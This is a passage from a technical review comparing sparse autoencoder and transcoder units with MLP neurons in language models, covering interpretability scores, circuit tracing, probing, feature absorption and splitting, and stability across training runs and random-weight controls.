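Finally, the 2023 SAEs used an L1 penalty, while the *Gemma Scope 2* transcoders are JumpReLU and the ones Shabalin and Piotrowski trained are JumpReLU or TopK. The L1 penalty favors units that merge neurons which fire together. Olah's toy transcoder also learned duplicate units and gave messier results with a standard L1 penalty than with a penalty closer to L0. But in a real model the L1 penalty could make units match neurons more or less often, and changing the codebase alone raised the share of activations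 from 20% to 29%. Separating these causes would require training SAEs on the MLP activations of a late gated layer, with and without the L1 penalty, and comparing them with transcoders of the same size at the same threshold.

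## Comparing SAE units with neurons as units of explanation

An SAE takes effort to train and reconstructs the layer imperfectly, so it's worth using only if its units explain the network better than the neurons do. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found SAE units much easier to interpret than neurons. The gap was smaller in comparisons from 2025 and 2026, partly because they used a stronger neuron baseline and measured different things.

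### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of SAE units with neurons should use the same part of the layer for both. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier work on tracing circuits compared SAE units with single entries of the MLP output. Those entries are arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream, so the poor results for them are not evidence against neurons. An SAE on the MLP output should instead be compared with the neurons that produce that output, using each neuron's output column as its decoder direction.

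The comparison should also use the same number of active units for SAEs and neurons. An SAE often has a few dozen active units per token, but a GELU or gated neuron is almost never exactly zero, so thousands of neurons count as active in an unmodified layer. The usual solution is to keep the $k$ strongest neurons and set the rest to zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend a $k$ of about 64, applied to each layer separately. A single activation threshold for the whole model wouldn't work in Qwen 3, because the threshold that keeps a given number of neurons grows about tenfold from early to late layers.

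In models with gated neurons, each neuron's positive and negative activations should count as separate units. Otherwise, a neuron with one clear meaning for each sign would look polysemantic.

The examples should come from the whole activation range, since a unit's strongest examples can leave out its other meanings. Dictionary size also affects tests that pick the best unit for each concept, because a transcoder with 262,144 units offers about 13 times as many candidates as the 20,480 half-neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B.

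### Human and automated scores in 2023

Bricken and colleagues met most of these conditions. They compared SAE units and neurons on the MLP activations of their one-layer model, whose ReLU neurons have no negative activations. They divided the full activation range of each unit or neuron, from zero to its maximum, into 11 evenly spaced intervals. A rater who didn't know which were which scored 412 intervals from a combined 162 units and neurons.

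The rater formed an interpretation from the example texts and from the next tokens that the unit made more likely. He then rated four things:

- his confidence in the interpretation (0 to 3)
- how well the most active tokens fitted it (0 to 5)
- how well the promoted tokens fitted it (0 to 3)
- how specific it was (0 to 3)

These ratings add up to at most 14. The rater could add one more point only if some promoted tokens didn't fit the interpretation but had clearly smaller effects than those that did. The median interval from an SAE unit scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

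The rater was Adam Jermyn, an author of the paper who had helped write the scoring rules. Hiding the labels may not have fully blinded him. Ye and colleagues later had a rater guess which of four methods had produced a unit, using only its activations on ten texts. That rater recognised plain neurons 86% of the time by their small, highly variable activations, but was right for only 13% to 28% of the other units, compared with 25% for random guessing. Jermyn might have noticed similar clues, though they seem unlikely to explain a 12-point gap.

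SAE units also did better than neurons in automated tests. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit from example texts, then used the explanation to predict the unit's activations on 540 new tokens. Its predictions were significantly better for SAE units.

In a second test, Claude used the same explanations to judge which tokens a unit promotes. The unit strongly promoted half of the tokens and the other half were random, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Claude averaged 74% for SAE units and 58% for neurons. SAE training uses no information about the model's predictions, so this result is harder to dismiss as a by-product of the training objective.

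SAE units were also more consistent between transformers. The median correlation between a unit's activations and those of its best match in the second transformer was 0.72 for SAE units and 0.46 for neurons. Some of the difference may come from having 4,096 possible matches for each SAE unit and only 512 for each neuron.

### Scoring neurons as if they were an SAE

An MLP layer already has the form of a dictionary, with the neurons' output columns as its directions. Ye and colleagues therefore evaluated neurons with SAEBench, a collection of automated tests designed for SAEs, and compared them with SAEs on the MLP output and, where available, transcoders.

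The table gives two of their scores for a middle layer of each model. For the explanation score, a language model describes a unit from example texts and then predicts whether the unit will fire on new ones. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that predicts a labelled property of the text from the units' activations.

| Units | Gemma 2 2B: explanation | Gemma 2 2B: probing | Llama 3.1 8B: explanation | Llama 3.1 8B: probing |
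|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the MLP output | 0.782 | 0.846 | 0.817 | 0.879 |
| Transcoder | 0.790 | 0.854 | not tested | not tested |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 | 0.751 | 0.876 |
| Ten strongest neurons per token | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.807 | 0.832 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.679 | 0.798 | 0.656 | 0.837 |

Keeping only the ten strongest neurons raises their explanation scores almost to the level of SAE units, but lowers their probing scores. Weak activations evidently make a neuron harder to describe but carry information that a classifier can use. The number of neurons kept can therefore make neurons look better or worse in a comparison.

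Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs offer only a very limited advantage over neurons, but the random-weight scores in the last row of the table make the difference in explanation scores look more important. In Gemma 2 2B, neurons with random weights score 0.679. Trained neurons score only 0.031 higher, while the SAE scores 0.103 higher. Ye and colleagues describe neurons as comparable or slightly better on probing, but the neurons' average is slightly lower than the SAE's in both models.

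Neurons do better than SAE units on absorption, which measures how far a dictionary splits a simple concept, such as "this word starts with S", among several units. In Gemma 2 2B, the SAE scored 0.087 and the neurons 0.000, where lower is better. But a low score doesn't show that the units are good, because units that never represent the concept can't split it. Even neurons with random weights scored 0.007.

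The SAE separated two properties that usually occur together, such as a person's gender and profession, better than the neurons did. In Gemma 2 2B, the SAE scored 0.170 and the neurons 0.041, where 1 is perfect separation. Ye and colleagues found this test highly unstable, so they treat it as supplementary.

A member of the research team also rated 200 units from Gemma 2 2B by hand, using the ten texts that activated each unit most strongly. The rater called a unit superficial if it responded to a surface pattern such as a particular word, and conceptual if it responded to something broader such as a topic.

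| Units (50 of each) | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Ten strongest neurons per token | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

Nearly equal numbers of SAE units and neurons are interpretable. The transcoder has almost twice as many interpretable units as either, but most of the extra ones are superficial.

In another sample, 23 of 50 neurons that closely matched one of the transcoder's decoder directions were interpretable, compared with 9 of 50 neurons without a match. The transcoder may therefore partly select for more interpretable neurons. But its units without a matching neuron weren't mostly noise, since 20 were rated interpretable and 23 uninterpretable.

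### Tracing subject-verb agreement

Ratings measure how easily people or language models can describe a unit, while circuit tracing measures how many units it takes to account for a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues traced circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. In this task, the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent".

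They measured the model's preference as the difference $m$ between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms. To test a circuit $C$, they kept the activations of its units and replaced every other unit's activation with its average over the dataset. A circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(M)$ is the preference of the whole model and $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference when all units have their average activation. If these are 4 and 0, and the circuit alone gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. For completeness, they replaced the circuit's activations with averages, left the others alone and computed the same ratio. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

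Circuits built from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from entries of the MLP output. A neuron usually writes to all 4,096 entries of Llama's residual stream, so a circuit may need thousands of output entries to preserve the effect of one neuron. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the neurons, unlike the output entries, form a privileged basis.

Changing the site closed much of the gap with SAEs, but circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than those of SAE units. The rest of the gap came from how Arora and colleagues chose which neurons to include. Testing every neuron separately would be slow, so attribution methods estimate each neuron's importance from gradients, which measure how fast $m$ changes as the neuron's activation changes.

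The first method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at ten points between a neuron's activation on the original sentence and its activation on a version with the subject's grammatical number changed. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the two activations. This takes ten backward passes, and the estimates can be noisy in deep networks.

The second method, RelP, needs only one backward pass. It treats the model as linear around the current input and computes

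$$\text{score}(v)=\big(v(x)-v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{linear}}}{\partial v},$$

where $v(x)$ and $v(x')$ are the neuron's activations on the original and changed sentences. To make the model linear, RelP holds some quantities at their current values when it computes gradients:

- In normalisation, it freezes the number that divides the vector.
- In attention, it freezes the weights that determine how much each token receives from the others.
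- In the gate $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)=g\,s(g)$, where $s$ is the logistic function, it freezes $s(g)$.
- Where the model multiplies two quantities, it halves the gradient passed to each.

Normalisation is an example of why this helps. Doubling every entry of a vector leaves its normalised version almost unchanged, so if we multiply each entry by its ordinary gradient, the contributions to any output add up to about zero, however large the output is. If we hold the divisor fixed, they add up to the output itself.

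The halving rule prevents double counting in gated neurons. If $g=3$ and $u=3$, the activation is about 8.6. With $s(g)$ frozen, multiplying each input by its gradient credits 8.6 to both $g$ and $u$, twice the activation in total. Halving gives each input 4.3, so the credits add up to the activation.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, and a circuit can include the same neuron at several token positions. RelP improved circuits of SAE units on the MLP output only slightly, so some of the SAE's earlier advantage came from an attribution method that worked poorly for neurons. Arora and colleagues used the linear model only to choose the neurons and tested the circuits in the original model, so the linear model couldn't inflate these scores.

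All the MLP SAEs in this comparison were trained on the MLP output, so we don't know whether units from an SAE trained on the activations would give even smaller circuits. People also can't necessarily understand a circuit just because it is small, and the agreement experiment didn't test what its 200 neurons mean.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues studied what neurons mean, using questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, the method found 257 important neurons in the chat version of the model. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, scaling the activations changed the model's top answer in line with the group's supposed role. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital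 of another state.

On most of 50 such questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state. This is good evidence that single neurons can have a clear role. But the 23 neurons are a hand-picked 9% of the circuit, and the researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Some behaviour that researchers explained with learned units also appears in single neurons. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found units that fire at particular character positions within a line, which helps determine where the model breaks the line. Shabalin and Piotrowski found eight similar transcoder units in layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, and seven of them closely followed one neuron's response to character position.

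### Replacing the whole layer

A good set of units should also be able to replace the MLP layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski compare two measures of this. One is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared error in the layer's output divided by the output's variance. The other is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the replacement. Both are zero for a perfect replacement.

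Squared error can differ from the effect on predictions because later layers don't use every part of the output equally. Suppose the correct output is (3, 4) and later layers use only the first entry. Replacing it with (3, 0) gives a squared error of 16 but doesn't change the predictions, while replacing it with (2, 4) gives an error of only 1 but changes the entry they use.

At first, keeping only the strongest neurons in Gemma 3 4B gave an FVU above 1, so a constant vector equal to the average output would have done better. Shabalin and Piotrowski think this is probably because the model normalises the MLP output, which makes the result sensitive to removing neurons.

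They then trained a linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons. For this model, the map has about 6.6 million weights per layer, compared with 1.3 billion in a transcoder with 262,144 units. With the correction, neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but still a higher FVU. The same pattern appeared in other models.

Two further additions, a connection from the layer's input to its output and a small learned term for each active neuron, reduced the FVU without improving the KL divergence. It's unclear how large the reduction was. According to the main text, the additions closed part of the gap with transcoders, but according to the appendix, the transcoders' FVU falls between that of neurons with only the linear map and neurons with the extra connection, which would mean the gap closed completely.

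Shabalin and Piotrowski take the result as evidence that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. However, they trained the correction to reduce KL divergence as well as FVU, and the transcoders got no such training, which may account for some of the neurons' advantage. A fairer test would train the same linear correction on the transcoders' outputs.

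Neurons didn't score best on every measure of replacement either. Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs for 30 prompts, tracing how units influence each other and the final prediction. They scored each set of units by the share of influence that passed through the units rather than through error terms. With 10 to 100 active units per token, the *Gemma Scope 2* transcoders scored higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders didn't.

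### Probing and two-word phrases

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared neurons and transcoders by sparse probing, on 113 yes-or-no tasks covering properties such as sentiment, language and whether a text contains code. For each task, they selected the units whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, trained a classifier on those units, and scored it by AUC.

Neurons scored higher on average than learned units in all nine pairings of a model with a learned dictionary. With one unit per task, neurons averaged between 0.837 and 0.883, and learned units between 0.785 and 0.849. In Gemma 3 4B, neurons scored higher on 70 tasks, the transcoder scored higher on 18, and they tied on 25. With 16 units per task, the gap in that model narrowed, with neurons averaging 0.919 and the transcoder 0.907.

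It's less clear whether the number of active units was equal. The paper's main text describes the neurons as thresholded, but one of its results tables describes them as dense, and the methods mention only splitting them by sign. This could matter a lot, since keeping only ten neurons per token lowered probing scores in Ye and colleagues' study. It might also help explain why neurons did better than SAE units here but slightly worse in that study.

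Most of the tasks on which transcoders did better involved detecting two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore tested 1,500 more phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", in the first six layers. For each phrase, half of the examples contained it and half contained only one of its words in the relevant position. In Gemma 3 4B, the best single transcoder unit averaged between 0.964 and 0.988, depending on the layer, and the best single neuron between 0.854 and 0.891. With eight neurons, the average rose to between 0.982 and 0.991.

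A classifier can score highly using several neurons even if none of them represents the phrase "prime factors". Suppose one neuron fires at strength 1 when the previous word is "prime", and another fires at strength 1 when the current word is "factors". Their sum is 2 for the phrase and 1 when only one of the words is present, so a classifier that applies a threshold of 1.5 to the sum would detect the phrase perfectly.

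Shabalin and Piotrowski checked for dedicated units by taking the best single unit for each phrase and looking at the text in a large sample that activated it most strongly. The table gives the share of phrases that appeared in that text.

| Model | Units | Share of phrases in the unit's top example |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | *Gemma Scope 2* transcoder | 75.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 0.0% |
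| Qwen 3 4B | TopK transcoder with nested dictionaries | 21.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Plain TopK transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neurons | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Neurons in the selectable blocks | 20.1% |

The first transcoder clearly has something the neurons lack. The neurons may still fire on these phrases despite their low figures, because a neuron can score low if it responds more strongly to something else.

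The two Qwen transcoders have nearly the same AUC but very different shares of matching phrases, so the training method matters at least as much as whether the units are learned. In training on nested dictionaries, smaller subsets of the dictionary must also reconstruct the layer. The last row is for a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons. Its neurons had about the same share of matching phrases as the better Qwen transcoder.

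All of these tests are on early layers, where transcoders have few neuron-aligned units, so they may favour transcoders more than tests on later layers would. Shabalin and Piotrowski are also unsure how far the original model represents these phrases as single features.

### How much the choice of examples explains

SAE units did far better than neurons in the 2023 study, which used examples from the whole activation range, but the two did about equally well in Ye and colleagues' human ratings, which used only examples from the top of the range. The choice of examples could explain the different results, but the studies also used different models, SAEs and raters.

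Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoder units on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, sampling excerpts either from the top of each unit's activation range or from the whole range. In each trial, a language model was given ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, and had to decide which of the two a new excerpt activated. The model did about as well on neurons as on transcoder units when the excerpts came from the top of the range, but noticeably worse on neurons when they came from the whole range.

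Suppose a neuron fires on 10,000 tokens in a sample. Its 200 strongest activations (2%) are all on the word "red", and the rest are on a mixture of unrelated words. A rater who sees the top ten activations would call the neuron monosemantic, but a rater who sees ten drawn evenly from the ranked list would see at most one example of "red".

Studies also differ in how they sample "the whole range" of activations. Bricken and colleagues used intervals of equal width, so strong activations counted as much as weak ones, however rare they were. Shabalin and Piotrowski used groups with equal numbers of activations. If 90% of a neuron's activations are below a tenth of its maximum, nine of ten equal-sized groups contain only weak activations, compared with one of ten equal-width intervals. Thresholding complicates this further by removing many of the weak activations before sampling.

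A neuron's strongest activations may matter most for circuit tracing, since strongly active neurons tend to contribute more to a prediction, but its weaker activations can matter too. When the most active transcoder unit on a token was neuron-aligned, the matching neuron typically ranked 12th in the layer. For the 32nd most active unit, it ranked around 250th. Keeping only the top 64 neurons would therefore often discard activity that the transcoder had picked up.

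The choice of examples doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Ye and colleagues' rater found 36 of 50 neurons uninterpretable even from their strongest examples, which fits the median score of 0 that Bricken and colleagues reported for neurons. The studies differ more on SAE units. The median interval from an SAE unit scored 12 out of 14 in Bricken and colleagues' 2023 study, but Ye and colleagues' rater found 35 of 50 SAE units uninterpretable.

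Looking only at the strongest examples should have made those SAE units look clearer, so something else must have lowered their ratings. Possible causes include the larger model, the different training site and the missing information about which tokens each unit promotes. Bricken and colleagues also excluded dead and ultra-rare units. The 2025 result is therefore stronger evidence that those particular SAEs had unclear units than that neurons in general are clear.

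### Neurons that remain unexplained

Another objection to replacing neurons with SAE units is that the transformer computes with its neurons. We could understand every SAE unit and still not know why a particular neuron fires or what it does.

An SAE on MLP activations does give a partial explanation. It describes the value of neuron $j$ as

$$x_j\approx b_j+\sum_i f_i\,d_{ij},$$

where $b_j$ and $d_{ij}$ are the neuron's entries in the decoder bias and in unit $i$'s decoder direction. Suppose a neuron that responds to several languages has a value of 2.0 on a Korean word. The bias might supply 0.3, a unit for Korean text 1.2 and other units 0.3, leaving an error of 0.2. On a Russian word, a different unit might supply most of the value. If we understand these units, we can see that the neuron's activity is a mixture and what is in it.

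This explanation leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error and any units we can't interpret. It also doesn't explain how the neuron's input weights detect Korean and Russian, because an SAE trained on the activations doesn't use the layer's input. A transcoder does use the input, but it can predict the output correctly with a different mechanism from the layer's, as Olah's toy example showed.

Shabalin and Piotrowski try to explain polysemantic neurons without replacing them. They collect up to 4,096 texts that strongly activate a neuron and record which other neurons are active on each. They then use a standard clustering algorithm to group the texts by those other neurons. They report that the groups are coherent, so the neuron seems to have several meanings that the other active neurons help to distinguish. In this approach, the unit of explanation is a neuron together with a few others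 that fire alongside it.

An SAE unit spread over several neurons could represent the same kind of combination, but Shabalin and Piotrowski found no general connection between their groups and the units that transcoders learn. They also cannot yet describe combinations of dozens or hundreds of neurons. These combinations are the hardest to explain one neuron at a time, and a learned unit would be most useful for them.

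## Testing a claim that SAE units are disentangled and meaningful

When a learned unit combines dozens of neurons, there is no single neuron to check it against. Researchers have to rely on other evidence, and it's easy to mistake evidence for one claim for evidence of a stronger one. The argument that an SAE has found disentangled, meaningful features usually rests on four claims:

1. Few units are active on each token.
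2. The units are not copies of neurons.
3. Each unit has one meaning.
4. The transformer uses what each unit represents.

None of the first three establishes the one after it. An SAE can be very sparse and still copy the neurons. For example, Bricken and colleagues trained transformers to have one active neuron at a time, and an SAE that copied every neuron in them would have one active unit per token.

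A unit that matches no neuron may be meaningless, like a random direction over 512 neurons. Accurate reconstruction doesn't rule this out. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE with unlimited units could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly with only one unit active. It could store each vector's direction in a separate unit, which would explain nothing about the model.

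A unit can also have one clear meaning without affecting the transformer. Suppose two neurons have identical output columns, and their values are (1.5, 0.5) on Korean text and (1, 1) on everything else. If the decoder bias is (1, 1), an SAE can represent the difference with a unit along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ that fires only on Korean. But the layer's output depends only on the sum of the two values, which is always 2, so removing this unit would not change the output.

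### How sparsity can merge features

Units are disentangled if properties that vary independently have separate units. Sparsity can work against this by favoring merged units. As the earlier comparison showed, when two features at right angles occur together at strength 1, the L1 penalty is 2 with separate units and $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ with one merged unit. A limit on the number of active units favors merging even more strongly, because merging halves the count.

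If the two features also occur separately, the SAE needs a third unit for their combination, so it can merge them only if it has units to spare. Suppose a layer represents 100 common words and 50 topics. Separate units for words and topics would take 150 units, with two active on each token. A unit for every word in every topic would take 5,000 units, with only one active on each token. The second scheme fits in an SAE with 16,384 units but not in one with 512.

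Bricken and colleagues saw something similar as they made their dictionaries larger. Their SAE with 512 units has a unit for "the" in mathematical prose, which promotes general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". Their SAE with 16,384 units has more specific versions, including one for machine learning that promotes "dataset" and "classifier" and one for abstract algebra that promotes "quotient" and "subgroup".

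They accept that the L1 penalty may have caused some of this merging, but reply that the transformer may really use combinations such as "the" in physics texts, because these allow sharper predictions. Suppose one feature for "the" raises the logit of every noun by 2, and another for physics raises the logit of every physics word by 2. Together they raise physics nouns by 4, but they also raise other nouns and physics verbs by 2. A dedicated feature for "the" in physics texts could raise only the physics nouns.

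Two separate features, one for physics and one for nouns, would together also promote physics nouns most, so the specific units' top words don't show whether the transformer computes anything specific to the combination. A more informative test is whether the merged unit gives other nouns and physics verbs the smaller boost expected from adding the two features. If it doesn't, the transformer probably does compute something specific to the combination.

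The reply is easier to accept for a word whose meaning depends on its context. Bricken and colleagues give the example of "die", which is an article in German and refers to death or dice in English. A general feature for "die" plus a feature for German would not predict the next word well.

If the transformer uses a single feature that combines two properties of the text, an SAE unit that merges those properties describes the feature correctly. An SAE with a separate unit for each property would be more disentangled but less faithful to the model. Anyone who claims that SAE units are disentangled therefore needs to specify whether they mean that the units separate properties of the text or features that the transformer uses.

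### Splitting

Larger dictionaries contain more specific units, a pattern Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. The SAE with 512 units has one unit for base64, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The SAE with 4,096 units has three, and the one with 16,384 has many more.

Two of the three are the letter and digit units described earlier. The third had no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. The strings that activated it most decoded to ordinary text, while the top examples for the other two units did not. Nobody had been looking for this distinction, which makes it good evidence that SAEs can help researchers discover things they wouldn't have thought to test for.

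Splitting also means that a unit's meaning depends on the dictionary's size. Bricken and colleagues suspect that an SAE with unlimited units would find some ideal set of features, and that smaller SAEs summarise groups of them. On this view, choosing the wrong number of units does limited harm, because we see the same features at a coarser resolution. But some units also merge as the dictionary grows, so the units of a large SAE are not always subdivisions of the units of a small one.

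### Absorption

Feature absorption is a more troublesome effect of sparsity. It occurs when one feature implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". The SAE may learn one unit for pigs and another that appears to represent all mammals but does not activate on pigs.

To see why, let $\mathbf{g}_1$ be the direction for "mammal" and $\mathbf{g}_2$ the direction for "pig", at right angles and with length 1. The activation vector is $\mathbf{g}_1$ for other mammals and $\mathbf{g}_1+\mathbf{g}_2$ for pigs. Let $\delta$ be the share of the mammal direction that the pig unit takes over, and give the two units these directions:

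| Unit | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal | $\mathbf{g}_1-\delta\,\mathbf{g}_2$ | $\mathbf{g}_1$ |
| Pig | $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}\;\mathbf{g}_2$ | $(\mathbf{g}_2+\delta\,\mathbf{g}_1)/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ |

For other mammals, only the mammal unit fires, at strength 1. For pigs, the mammal unit has activation $1-\delta$ and the pig unit $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1, but the total activation on pigs is

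$$1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls from 2 with no absorption to 1.62 at $\delta=0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta=1$. At that point the mammal unit doesn't fire on pigs at all. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves the same kind of result for a family of SAE weights. Reconstruction stays perfect while the sparsity cost falls as absorption increases, provided the more specific feature sometimes occurs.

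Absorption can happen even in an SAE with the correct number of units. Merging independent features requires an extra unit, but absorption doesn't, because the "pig" feature never occurs without the "mammal" feature.

A rater who looks only at the texts on which a unit fires won't notice absorption. Karvonen and colleagues describe a unit for words starting with S that might fire on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. Every word it fires on fits the label, so to find the missing 5% we have to start from a set of words that begin with S and check which ones the unit doesn't fire on.

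Bricken and colleagues checked both directions for their case studies by correlating each unit with a simple computed score for its supposed subject. The correlation was 0.8 for DNA, 0.74 for Arabic script, 0.55 for Hebrew script and 0.38 for base64. A low correlation can result from flaws in the score rather than the unit. The base64 score also responds to hexadecimal strings, which have their own unit. Most of the disagreements in the displayed DNA examples were real DNA sequences that the score missed because of spaces or punctuation.

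Absorption also isn't inevitable. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that splitting and absorption don't appear in its transcoders by default, though some changes to training can cause them. The Matryoshka SAE is trained on nested dictionaries, so its first units must reconstruct the activations on their own. This encourages a general unit such as "mammal" to fire on pigs too, because the smaller dictionary may not include the pig unit.

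Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption and on several tests of whether concepts have separate units. They did slightly worse on the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction, so choosing an SAE by reconstruction error alone would have meant picking a less disentangled one.

### Training the SAE again

If an SAE finds features that exist in the transformer, another SAE with different random starting weights should find them too. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. When they trained SAEs with 131,000 units on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, SAEs with different starting weights shared only 30% of their units. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations rather than a complete list of the features the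 model uses.

ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. This counts in favour of L1, but stability doesn't show that the units are correct. If merging two features lowers the penalty, it does so in every run, so several SAEs may learn the same merged unit.

The units that recur across training runs may also be the ones that add least to a list of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a unit as recurring if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a single unit in the other run.

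| Units in the transcoder | Recurring units | Recurring and neuron-aligned | Neuron-aligned share of recurring units | Recurring units that match no neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 78% | 2,200 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 74% | 3,400 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 67% | 5,400 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 62% | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 48% | 11,500 |

At every transcoder size, around nine in ten neuron-aligned units recur. Of the other units, about 9% recur in the smallest transcoder and 1% in the largest. The total number of stable units grows little with transcoder size, as Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude, but the number that match no neuron rises fivefold, so the larger transcoders do find reproducible units beyond the neurons.

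Many units in these TopK transcoders stayed close to their random starting directions, so they don't match between two runs. Longer training might increase the number that do. JumpReLU transcoders also have a substantial number of recurring units that match no neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these units. The proportions may also differ for SAEs on MLP activations.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated the probability that each unit has a similar counterpart in an independently trained SAE. Stable units carried most of the information that matters for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Unstable units individually had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. If this holds generally, a low share of recurring units makes an SAE look worse than it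 is.

Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that unstable units aren't just noise. Suppose a feature can point in any direction within a plane, with no direction preferred. Three units spaced 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point in the plane using positive activations, and a second SAE with its three units rotated by 60 degrees does so equally well. No unit in one SAE has a cosine above 0.5 with any unit in the other, so none would count as shared, although both sets of units span the same plane. The researchers show this in a synthetic model, where training recovers the subspace but not the same individual units.

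A fair comparison of two SAEs should also look at their activations. In the earlier example with four directions over four neurons, features 1 and 2 together gave the same activation vector as features 3 and 4. Two SAEs could learn those four directions perfectly and still turn on different pairs for that vector. Nelson and colleagues prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable activations. They also modified the SAE, in part by allowing negative activations, and the modified SAEs were more stable than standard TopK SAEs and had lower reconstruction error. So some of the disagreement between seeds comes from the design of the SAE and can be reduced.

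### Training the transformer again

Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs on two separately trained transformers. SAE units had closer matches across the two models (median correlation 0.72) than neurons did (0.46).

Another test checked whether the matching units help predict the same tokens. For each token, it multiplied a unit's activation by the unit's effect on the logit of the next token in the text, then correlated these products between the two models. This measure agreed well with the correlation between activations, even though the units' effects on the whole vocabulary often looked very different.

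The result makes it unlikely that the units are an accident of one training run. But the two transformers had the same design and were trained on the same dataset. A unit that fires on every instance of "nature" could appear in both because the word is in the text. The match would then be evidence of a recurring pattern in the data, but not of a computation that both models learned.

### Transformers with random weights

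To separate patterns in the data from what the transformer learned, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their trained model, which kept the distribution of the weights but destroyed their structure. An SAE trained on the shuffled model learned many units that fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Other units fired on seemingly arbitrary subsets of contexts such as code, and the researchers couldn't explain them.

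Units from the shuffled model had a higher median automated interpretability score than those from the trained model because more of them were single-token units. A unit that always fires on the word "nature", for example, is easy to describe and predict. Among the remaining units, the trained model's scored higher, and the shuffled model's were about as hard to explain as polysemantic neurons. Human ratings were also higher for the trained model.

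Testing the units' effects on predictions distinguished the trained model from the shuffled one. When Claude judged which tokens a unit promotes, it was about 74% accurate for the trained model's SAE units but no better than guessing for the shuffled model's.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained mostly TopK SAEs on the residual stream of the trained models and of versions with random weights. A language model explained 100 units from each SAE and then judged whether highlighted tokens in new text activated those units.

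The scores for trained and random models were often similar, especially for the largest model. But the scores fell to nearly chance when the researchers gave the trained model a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding. The random transformers evidently pass on some structure from the text that the SAE can find.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models in how widely each unit's activation is spread over different tokens, which they measured using entropy. A unit that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, which suggests more abstract units, but stayed low in the random models.

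Heap and colleagues say that an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores clearly separate trained and random models. According to that study's appendix, scores based on predictions did separate them, but scores based on activations did not clearly do so. The two studies therefore agree more than Heap and colleagues' description suggests.

Given these results, a high interpretability score needs to be compared with the score from a model with random weights. SAEs on trained transformers may still find more than patterns in the data. Heap and colleagues mention an earlier study of chess-playing transformers in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

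### Dictionaries with random parts

Another control keeps the trained transformer and restricts what the SAE can learn. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three such versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and training changes only the rest of the SAE.
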